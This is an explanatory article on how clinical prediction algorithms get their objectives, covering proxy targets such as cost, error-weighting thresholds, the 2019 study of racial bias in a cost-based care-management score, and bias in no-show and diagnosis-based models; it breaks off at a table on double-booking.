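# What clinical algorithms are built to maximise: objectives, proxies and accountability in healthcare AI

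## Where does a clinical algorithm's objective come from?

Clinical algorithms turn data about a patient into a score or recommendation for a decision-maker. Hospitals use them to choose which patients get extra nursing support and to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Insurers use them to estimate how long a patient will need a bed in a nursing facility. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations that want to check their own software, uses the term "algorithm" for any quantitative information given to a decision-maker to inform a decision. That covers a points score for the risk of dying that is simple enough to work out by hand, as well as a model that draws on a patient's entire history of insurance claims.

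A clinical algorithm's objective is whatever its builders and users have set it up to maximise or minimise, which may be patients' health, spending, hospital stays or the number of appointments people keep. The objective depends on four things: the quantity the model predicts, the weight that training gives to different errors, the cut-off at which someone acts on the score, and the rules, staff targets and payments that surround its use. A model can predict its chosen quantity almost perfectly and still serve a poor aim because of the other three.

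### How a predictive model is trained

The developer starts with records of past patients. Each patient's record contains inputs, such as age, diagnoses and earlier bills, and a target (or label), such as whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a computer applies the formula to the past patients' inputs, compares each prediction with the recorded target, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the total error, repeating these steps until the error stops falling. The loss function is the rule that sets how much each error counts. After training, the developer can enter a new patient's inputs and get a score, often a probability.

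A common loss function for yes-or-no outcomes is the negative log-likelihood. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) explains that it rewards good probability estimates across the whole range from 0 to 1. If the model gives an event probability p, the penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. For example, a patient who returned to hospital adds 0.11 to the total penalty if the model had put the chance of return at 90%, and 2.30 if it had put the chance at 10%. Training reduces this total, but whether a low total benefits patients depends on choices that people make before and after training.

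### The target

A model can only learn to predict something that is in the data, and the data often don't include what the decision-maker wants to know. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome that people care about but cannot observe, also called the ideal target, and Y for the recorded proxy that the model predicts instead. For example, Y* might be a patient's need for care, and Y the cost of that patient's care.

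An organisation can use a model without noticing the gap between the model's target and the ideal target. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a hypothetical health system whose staff rely on a "risk engine". When asked which variable the software predicts, the team leader answers that it predicts risk. According to the developer's promotional material, it predicts each patient's total medical spending over the next year, but the team has been using the score to find people whose health is likely to get worse. Routine accuracy checks would not catch the mismatch, because the model predicts spending well. When the gap is larger for some groups than for others, the result is label choice bias. In the best-known case in this field, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

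Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, seven of them in healthcare, and found that they mostly made do with the data at hand when choosing a target for a model to predict. They wanted the target to be valid, but also to be simple, predictable and portable to other settings, and to need little time and few resources. When a candidate proved too hard to predict, some swapped it for another. Fifteen interviews cannot show how often this happens, but they do show how a target close to patients' needs can be passed over for a more convenient one. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) describes how managers removed from patient care can fix the target early to suit priorities such as long-term savings, which leaves front-line staff with a tool that does not fit the decisions they face.

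### Weighing one error against another

A model that sorts patients into two groups will flag some people who do not need treatment and miss some who do. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy, the share of patients sorted correctly, counts both mistakes as equally bad. In medicine they rarely are, so somebody has to decide how much worse one is than the other, usually by setting the threshold, the score above which an action follows.

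Suppose a needless treatment costs C1 and a missed case costs C2, where cost means harm of any sort, with money included if the decision-maker chooses to count it. Take a patient whose risk of having the disease is p. The expected cost of treating is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of not treating is p × C2. Treatment is the better choice when (1 − p) × C1 is smaller than p × C2, which rearranges to:

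p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Pauker and Kassirer brought this kind of reasoning into medicine in 1975. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derives a threshold above which a doctor should order a test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing.

If a missed case counts as nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the formula gives a treatment threshold of 10%. If the two count as equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Among 100 patients who each have a 20% risk, treating everyone means 80 needless treatments, and treating no one means 20 missed cases. Under the first weighting, the total harm is 80 from treating and 180 from not treating, so the doctor should treat. Under equal weighting, the totals are 80 and 20, so the doctor should not treat. The model gives these patients the same risk scores in both cases, and the decision changes only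 because the objective does.

Few doctors could put figures on C1 and C2 if asked directly. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) suggest asking a urologist how many men they would biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. An answer of "no more than 10" means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, which gives a threshold of 10%. An answer of 20 gives 5%. The same ratio is used to calculate net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly flagged minus C1/C2 times the share wrongly flagged. In their worked example, 25 of 100 men have aggressive cancer, and a new blood marker is high in 72 men, 22 of whom have the cancer. At the 10% threshold, C1/C2 is 1/9, so a biopsy for everyone scores 25 − 75/9, or 16.7, while a biopsy only for men with a high marker scores 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. The clinic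 therefore does better to ignore the marker. At a 20% threshold, C1/C2 is 1/4 and using the marker scores higher, by 9.5 to 6.25, so the marker's usefulness depends on a value judgement about how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to find one cancer.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, observe that in practice clinical guidelines commonly apply one conventional threshold to everybody, though the best threshold can differ between patients. They cite an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. Under the formula, that threshold treats a missed case as about 59 times as bad as a needless course of treatment, whether or not the guideline's writers intended that ratio. Even a 50% threshold implies a ratio. *ΔCt-informed,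 calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of a model for detecting antibiotic-resistant wound infections, reports results at 50% as a neutral reference point and notes that this weights the two errors equally.

The formula also requires scores that behave like probabilities, at least near the threshold. Of the patients with a score of 10%, about one in ten should turn out to have the disease. Statisticians call this calibration, and not every commercial score is designed to have it. Version 2 of the sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that this score is not an absolute probability. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial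 evaluation but lets each health system choose its own. If the score were a probability, a threshold of 25% would imply that a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm. Because it is not, a hospital cannot infer a ratio from the threshold until it has checked what proportion of its patients with a score of 25 go on to develop sepsis.

A developer can put the same judgement into the loss function instead. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) lists reweighting the loss among the traditional techniques for cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. If each missed case counts nine times over in training, a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a score of about 50%, because the weighting multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by nine. A 50% threshold on that model selects roughly the same patients as a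 10% threshold on the unweighted one. Anyone who looked only at the threshold would think the model weighted missed cases and false alarms equally.

It is unclear whether building clinical values into training helps much. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, proposed that training on net benefit would in some cases serve patients better than training on an unweighted loss. Gorgels and colleagues tested this with a smoothed version of net benefit, on heart-disease data from the Framingham study and on 44 other datasets. They found no consistent gain on the Framingham data. On the other datasets, logistic regression, the simplest type of model they tested, improved a little (from 0.567 to 0.577 on a standardised scale, with a confidence interval for the gain that just includes zero), and more flexible types did not improve. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net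 benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, similarly found little advantage in changing the training objective. They built models of ten-year cardiovascular risk to guide statin prescribing, and adding fairness terms to the objective typically did no more for any patient group than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. Their result holds only if errors in the recorded outcome do not differ between groups, and choosing a threshold cannot correct a target that measures spending instead of illness.

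### Rules, staff targets and payments

Often something other than the costs of error, such as staff capacity, determines the threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts thresholds based on a model's predictive performance with thresholds that match staff capacity. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for a new warning score in intensive care, would have the clinical team agree an "alert budget" before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit calculates each patient's score six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of them trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day; if the unit will accept only two, the alert rate must stay below 1.7%. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* also ties the threshold to intensive-care beds and staff numbers. This is sensible, because alerts don't protect patients if nurses have learned to ignore them. But it means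 that the same risk can bring a doctor to the bedside in one hospital and not in another, and that a hospital implicitly gives less weight to avoiding missed cases when it loses staff.

Managers add their own rules, and these can turn a score from advice that staff may freely overrule into something close to an order, without any change to the code. This happens when a manager counts how often each nurse departs from the score, or sets a quota that staff can meet only by following it.

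Financial interests are another source of objectives. Most of the documented cases are American, so some US health insurance terms need defining. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative, in which the government pays insurers to cover people entitled to Medicare. Prior authorisation is the approval a doctor or hospital must get from an insurer before the insurer will pay for a service. Post-acute care is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay.

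Medicare Advantage now covers 35 million people, or 55% of those eligible, and 46% of its members are in plans owned by UnitedHealth Group or Humana (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, 2026). The government pays 14% more per member than it would spend on similar people in traditional Medicare, an extra $76 billion in 2026.

What each party can gain from an algorithm depends on how care is paid for. Under payment per service, a provider earns a fee for each visit, test or procedure. Under a fixed payment per patient, an insurer or clinic receives a set sum and must cover whatever care the patient needs.

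| Party | Payment per service | Fixed payment per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Gains ready access to care; risks needless treatment and a share of more bills | Gains from prevention; risks delay or refusal of useful care |
| Clinician | Earns more by doing more | Keeps what is left over if the practice holds the fixed sum; loses money on patients who need a lot |
| Hospital | Earns from each extra procedure | Bears the cost of each admission if it holds the fixed sum |
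| Insurer | Faces a larger bill whenever providers do more | Keeps the difference between the fixed sum and what it spends on care |
| Software supplier | Can sell tools that find more billable work | Can sell tools that cut spending |
| Government | Pays for volume, and cannot easily predict the total | Gets a predictable bill; may overpay, and may not see care that patients never received |

Real payment arrangements mix the two. A Medicare Advantage plan receives a fixed monthly amount for each member, adjusted for the illnesses on the member's record, but may pay a nursing facility by the day. Another week in the facility then earns the facility money and costs the plan money, whether or not the stay helps the patient recover. Professional duty, the law and the bonuses that Medicare pays to plans with good quality scores all limit the effect of these incentives, but the incentives still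 affect which models organisations buy and how they use them. For example, a clinic on fixed payments could use an accurate forecast of hospital admissions to send a nurse to patients early, while a hospital paid per admission has less reason to want the forecast.

### Two senses of "black box"

People who try to find out an algorithm's objective from outside often complain of a black box, which can mean either that the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that a company keeps it secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Some models are both. Outsiders at least know which variables a complicated but public model uses and can study its parts, whereas they may be unable even to run test cases through a secret model, however simple its formula. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether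 a defendant will be arrested again. Secrecy also encourages complexity, since a competitor could work out a very simple formula from its results. *How the machine thinks* adds technical illiteracy as a separate source of opacity, because the people an algorithm affects may not understand its code even when they can inspect it.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle than complexity to learning a clinical algorithm's objective. A company can briefly state what even the most complex neural network predicts and where the threshold lies, if it wants to. Complexity obscures how the model turns a patient's data into a score, which is what explanation methods try to describe. A model that is easy to understand can still have the wrong target. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data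 was real, because hospitals had treated those patients aggressively and more of them survived. But doctors deciding who needed a bed wanted to know the risk with all else equal, and the model would have given asthmatics low priority if nobody had caught the problem in time. Even full access to the code would not reveal staff quotas and payment contracts, because they are not in the software.

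## What happens when an algorithm predicts cost in place of illness?

Outsiders can seldom see which target a company used to train its model, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the inputs, scores and target of a widely sold commercial model, along with records of what later happened to the patients. The model predicted medical spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but a hospital that used the score to find sick people passed over many Black patients who needed help.

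The researchers did not name the product. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), it was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, the health-services division of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

### The programme and the patients

The hospital in the study used the score to fill places in a "high-risk care management" programme. Such programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will gain the most. Those patients are hard to identify, because hospitals would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that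 the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, and then look for a model that predicts need.

The sample came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Their average age was 51. All were insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare. Under its contracts with these insurers, the hospital bore some of the financial risk of the patients' care. It automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received background information on each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

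The model's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, all taken from the previous year's insurance claims. The developer excluded race. The model was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

### Patients with the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues tested for bias by comparing the average outcomes of Black and white patients who had the same score. If R is the score and H is a measure of illness in the following year, the score treats the two groups alike with respect to illness when

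E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

where E means the average. The same test works for cost, or for anything else in the records.

Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings showed that, across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The difference in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points. From earlier diabetes studies, the researchers calculated that this difference implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

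To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a different selection. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A model trained to predict illness would not necessarily reach that share. It would have to forecast illnesses that the simulation took from existing records. It would also bring in sick white patients whom the cost score had missed, whereas the simulation only swapped white patients for Black ones. When the researchers built such a model, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top 3%.

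The same test showed almost no gap in costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who audited the model by comparing its predictions with actual costs would have concluded that it was fair.

### Why an accurate cost forecast understates illness

Care for sicker people generally costs more, which makes cost look like a good proxy for illness, but spending also depends on whether a sick person gets care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for planned surgery in hospital and for specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

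Obermeyer and colleagues list several causes of this gap that earlier research supports, though they did not measure them. Even with insurance, poorer patients can struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Many Black patients trust the health system less, which some researchers trace to past abuses such as the Tuskegee study. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

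Unequal access to care can change a patient's score. In an invented example, Anna and Beth are both 58 and have equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease. Anna lives near a clinic, sees a kidney specialist and had a planned operation last year, so her insurer paid $12,000. Beth works shifts, lives an hour from the clinic by bus and cancelled most of her appointments, so her insurer paid $4,000. Past spending is a good guide to future spending, and the model correctly predicts $11,000 for Anna and $5,000 for Beth. If the programme takes patients with predicted costs above $10,000, Anna gets a nurse and Beth, who has trouble getting care, does not.

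The same arithmetic applies to groups. If insurers spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on one group and $1,600 on another, a predicted cost of $8,000 corresponds to four conditions in the first group and five in the second. A more accurate forecast of spending would not close this gap, because the error is in the choice of target, which is why it is called label choice bias. Leaving race out of the inputs would not help either, because Beth's claims would still include her low bills.

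### Training the same model on other targets

If the target caused the bias, changing the target should reduce it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of test patients each model scored highest.

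| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, and the group still accounted for almost as much avoidable cost (18.2% against 18.7%). The main loss was in the group's share of total cost, which matters little to a care-management programme. According to the researchers, such programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to hospital admission, and they increase spending on primary care and home care. Even a hospital aiming only to save money would have had reason to prefer the avoidable-cost model, which did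 better than the total-cost model on both avoidable costs and illness.

Doctors had a chance to correct the scores, because they reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. A simulated lottery that enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score level produced a group that was 18.3% Black, which was not a statistically significant difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Sicker patients were therefore available at the same scores, but the enrolment process mostly did not select them. Besides doctors' decisions, administrative rules also affected enrolment, including rules about where a patient's practice was located.

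After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers, who were working without pay, hoped the company would include the improvements in a future version.

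Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a 2019 news report archived in the AI Incident Database. The company said that cost was only one of many pieces of information meant to guide selection, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The enrolment figures weaken that defence, at least for this hospital, because its doctors had more information than the score and the result was still close to random selection.

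### Why more data can make the choice worse

Another possible remedy is to keep the cost target and give the model more information about each patient. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this can backfire when the target is a proxy.

Their main example comes from the criminal courts, where judges want to know who will commit another crime but the data only cover arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Yet a model that predicts arrests will give that person the higher score if it has neighbourhood as an input, because heavier policing also leads to more future arrests. Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting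 arrests but worse at predicting crime.

In healthcare, past spending can have the same effect. As before, let Y* be a patient's true need and Y the recorded cost. One model predicts Y from some basic inputs X, such as diagnoses, and a fuller model predicts Y from X and an extra input Z, such as past spending. Suppose there is enough data for each model to make the best possible prediction from its inputs. The theorem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove can then be put this way:

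change in mean squared error on Y* from adding Z = V − 2K

Here V is the variance of the fuller model's predictions among patients with the same X, and K is the covariance between those predictions and true need among the same patients, both averaged over all values of X. Adding the input helps only if K is more than half of V. It does harm whenever the new differences between patients are unrelated to need, because K is then zero and V is positive.

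Anna and Beth have the same diagnoses and the same need, say 10 on some scale. A model that uses only their diagnoses scores both at 10, with no error. Adding past spending changes Anna's score to 12 and Beth's to 8. V is then 4 and K is 0, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 4. If Anna's true need had been 12 and Beth's 8, K would have been 4 and the same input would have cut the error from 4 to 0. The theorem also explains why developers usually expect more data to help. When the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, K equals V, and extra inputs do not increase the error.

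Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on the artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released in place of confidential patient records. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs covering patients' current health, past spending, age, sex and race, and the simpler one used 128 inputs, all about current health. At every programme size they tried, the simpler model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

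The experiment removed past spending and demographic details together, so it does not show which of them caused the problem. Removing inputs is also a second-best remedy. The researchers could check their choice of inputs against recorded illness, but anyone with good data on illness could train the algorithm to predict illness directly. Without such data, a developer has to judge from knowledge of the health system whether an input reflects need more than access. The result is most useful as a warning to hospitals that a supplier advertising hundreds of inputs may be offering a better forecast of cost rather than of illness.

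### Spotting a poor target early

The 2019 analysis needed years of linked claims and medical records for tens of thousands of patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a method that can flag a doubtful target from a much smaller sample, before anyone trains the final model.

The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's record and then reconstructs it. The researchers train it on increasing numbers of patients from one group who share a label, such as Black patients classed as high-risk, and measure how quickly the reconstruction error falls. They use the shape of that curve to estimate how many patients the network needs to represent the group well. The AEquity value is the base-2 logarithm of that number. Two groups should have similar values if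 the label identifies similar patients in each, so a large difference means that "high-risk" probably describes different kinds of patients in the two groups.

Gulamali and colleagues applied this method to the three targets from the 2019 study, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. When total cost defined who was high-risk, the values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47, which means the network needed about 1.4 times as many patients from one group as from the other. The difference was also statistically significant for avoidable cost, but not for chronic conditions (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). The method therefore supported the same target as the full study. Among low-risk patients, however, the difference was significant for all three targets, though smallest for chronic conditions.

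This tested the method on a problem whose answer was already known. The researchers also applied it to a national health survey to choose how many years ahead to predict death. They chose five years because the gap between Black and white participants was smaller for death within five years (0.60) than for death within one year (1.00).

AEquity can rank only recorded targets, and it does not reveal why two groups differ. It measures how hard a group's records are to learn, and two groups' records could be equally hard to learn even if one group was sicker. A small gap between groups on this measure is therefore weaker evidence than a direct comparison of patients' health at equal scores, the check that Obermeyer later set out for health organisations in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*.

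### How far the 2019 result holds

The detailed evidence comes from one hospital and one product. The manufacturer replicated the result nationally, which makes it unlikely that the hospital was an exception, though the replication covered only commercially insured patients. Other products may well have the same problem, because cost was the usual target across the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But the size of the gap depends on how unequal patients' access to care is, so the 17.7% and 46.5% figures should not be applied to other hospitals.

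Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of illness too. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues point out in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) that a missing diagnosis may mean only that nobody tested the patient. If Beth keeps cancelling appointments, her kidney disease may never appear in her records, and a model trained to predict diagnoses will underestimate how ill she is too. Blood tests have the same weakness, since only people who were tested have results. In the 2019 sample, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than white patients (4.3 against 4.9) despite having more recorded illnesses (1.9 against 1.2). This suggests that any error in the study's estimate of the health gap made the gap look smaller than it was. It also suggests that a model retrained on diagnoses would keep some of the bias.

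A harder problem is the assumption that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care. A nurse may do little for someone in the last stage of heart failure and a great deal for someone who could end up in hospital for the first time after missing one prescription. None of the three targets measures benefit. Measuring it would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning places at random. The 2019 study shows that the cost score ranked patients poorly by illness and that Black patients lost places as a result, but it does not show that ranking by illness would improve health the most.

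Cost is also the right target for some purposes. A hospital that has agreed to bear the financial risk of its patients' care needs to know what they will cost next year, so Beth's $5,000 is the correct answer for that hospital. UnitedHealth made a similar point in October 2019, after New York's insurance and health regulators told it to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. The Star Tribune reported the company's reply that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, and Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice because care-management programmes exist partly to save money. The problem arises when a hospital uses a cost forecast to decide who is sick enough for help, and a supplier that markets the forecast for that purpose shares the responsibility.

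### Cost-based scores in 2025 and 2026

Seven years after the study, at least one large public programme still selects patients by predicted cost. Washington State's Health Home programme provides care coordinators for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. To qualify, a person must have one chronic condition and be at risk of a second. According to the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Transition and Phase-Out Plan* (2025), the state considers people at risk of a second condition if they score at least 1.5 on a tool called PRISM. A score of 1.5 means the state expects the person's medical costs over the next year to be 50% above the average for disabled people on Medicaid. The Washington Administrative Code also defines the risk score as a measure of expected healthcare costs over the next twelve months.

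A public summary can easily obscure what a score predicts. The federal *Medicaid Health Home State Profile* (updated March 2026) describes eligibility as one chronic condition and a risk of developing another "based on a predictive risk score", with no mention of cost. A reader would reasonably assume the score predicts illness. Finding out whether PRISM disadvantages Black clients, as Impact Pro did, would require the same comparison of health at equal scores. Everyone in the programme has Medicaid, so differences in insurance matter less than they might elsewhere. But a client who rarely manages to see a doctor could still score below 1.5 for that reason alone.

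California has moved away from predicting cost. The California Welfare and Institutions Code requires the risk algorithms in Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, to reduce racial and other biases by considering how ill people are relative to the care they use, along with risk factors other than cost and past use. The California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (August 2026) describes the state's own algorithm, a set of 13 models, none of which predicts total spending. Some predict adverse events, such as a serious deterioration in physical or mental health, and others predict housing instability. Another group predicts which people will go without recommended care despite known health risks, so it could pick out someone like Beth because of her missed appointments. Among adults, these predictions of under-use account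 for a large part of the high-risk group.

The California models are still trained on insurance claims, which don't record undiagnosed illness. The state also limited the high-risk group to about 10% of members, because health plans can follow up with only a limited number of people. At that limit, the adult high-risk group included 23% of the people who went on to have one of the predicted outcomes within a year. The California Department of Health Care Services has not yet decided how health plans must use the algorithm. For now, the plans must have their own risk-scoring methods, and many have relied on proprietary tools, which the department says often focus on past cost and use of services.

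## What goes wrong when the target is service use, attendance or adherence?

Developers who give up cost as a target usually turn to something else that hospitals, insurers and pharmacies already record, such as visits, diagnoses, kept appointments or filled prescriptions. These measures depend partly on whether the patient could get to a clinic, whether a doctor ordered a test and what the medicine cost, even though they sound closer to health than a bill does. A model trained on them learns the combined effect of health and these other factors. The harm depends on how an organisation uses the score, because it can use the same forecast to justify giving a patient more help or less.

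### Visits and diagnoses

A stroke enters the records only if the person goes to hospital and a doctor there suspects a stroke and tests for it. Ignoring mistakes in the test itself:

P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(goes to hospital, given a stroke) × P(tested, given a stroke and a visit)

Suppose 2% of the people in each of two towns have a stroke. In the first town, 90% of stroke patients go to hospital and doctors test 90% of those who arrive, so 1.62% of residents have a recorded stroke. In the second town, both figures are 70%, so only 0.98% do. A model that predicts recorded strokes perfectly will rate the second town's risk about 40% lower than the first's, although the true risk is the same.

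Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, found signs that a model built to predict strokes from health records was partly predicting who uses care. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps, colonoscopies and sinusitis all predicted a stroke, though none is a likely cause. More plausibly, people who see a doctor about sinusitis or attend a colonoscopy are also more likely to be diagnosed when they have a stroke. "Moral hazard" is economists' term for people's tendency to use more care when an insurer pays. If a hospital gave preventive treatment to the patients with the highest scores, some of it would go to people who were simply heavy users of care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that health data measure both the inputs and the outcome imperfectly, so better inputs would not fully solve this.

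Medical records can miss many strokes. In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, a draft paper on hospitals in Florida, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) use later events, which often reveal strokes that the first doctor missed. They find that doctors miss strokes in Black patients roughly twice as often as in other patients, mostly because they test Black patients less. A model trained on the first diagnosis would learn from these missed cases as if the patients were healthy.

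Doctors also make testing errors that have little to do with race. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) found that doctors test too many low-risk patients for heart attack and too few high-risk ones. They suggest this is partly because doctors give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain. A patient who has a heart attack without these signs is then less likely to be tested, and so less likely to count as a case in a model's training data.

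To measure the resulting bias directly, researchers need a population in which everyone took the test. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used data on 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 from a US national health survey. The survey included a blood test for diabetes and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed it. The researchers trained models on age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity to predict two different targets. The first was diabetes found by either the blood test or a doctor, and the second was a doctor's diagnosis alone.

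The diagnosis-only model underestimated the true risk in every group, and the error was worst for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Including race in the inputs did not prevent this. With the combined target, the model that included race gave scores that matched the observed rates in each group. The researchers take 1.5% as the risk above which a patient usually benefits from screening, so someone with a true risk of 2% and a score of 1.2% would not get a blood test. If that person had diabetes and nobody found it, they would enter the next set of training data as healthy.

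Hospitals rarely have blood tests for everyone, so most developers cannot copy this remedy. They could still check a diagnosis-based model against a survey of this kind before selling it.

### What a missed appointment records

Attendance records show whether a patient came, but they usually leave out the reason for a missed appointment. Beth, the invented shift worker from the previous section, may miss one because her manager changed the rota. Other patients don't know they have an appointment. PAIR Center's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* describes a survey of 186 patients who had missed an appointment, in which 22% gave this lack of knowledge as the reason, more than gave any other.

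Clinics control some of the causes of missed visits. *Nudging New York* analysed 53,149 visits to 11 clinics serving disadvantaged patients in New York City. The strongest predictor of a missed visit was whether the clinic had assigned the patient to a clinician with a regular list of patients, and the next strongest was how far ahead the appointment was booked. A no-show score turns facts like these into a number attached to the patient, and a manager who sees only that number may conclude that the patient is unreliable.

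Many clinics respond to expected absences by overbooking, giving two patients the same time in the hope that only one will come. Individual no-show scores let a clinic choose which patients to double-book. According to The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023), the health-records company Epic developed a tool that used past no-shows as an input and apparently encouraged clinics to double-book patients on low incomes. In a 2020 case study of a commercial health record, described by HealthLeaders, doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, objected to predicting absences from traits such as ethnicity, financial class, religion and body mass index. *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of that work, notes that patients can suffer when everyone booked into the slot turns up.

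### Who waits when a clinic double-books

A small example shows why an efficient schedule makes some patients more likely to wait than others. A clinic has half-hour slots at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00, and four patients need one. Anna and Carl each have a 90% chance of coming, while Beth and Dan each have a 60% chance. On average three of the four will come, so the clinic books two patients for 10:00 and one in each earlier slot. If both 10:00 patients arrive, the doctor picks one at random to see first. The other waits 30 minutes, and the doctor finishes 30 minutes late.

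| Patients sharing the 10:00 slot | Chance that both come | Expected waiting, all patients | Expected idle time for the doctor | Who may have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
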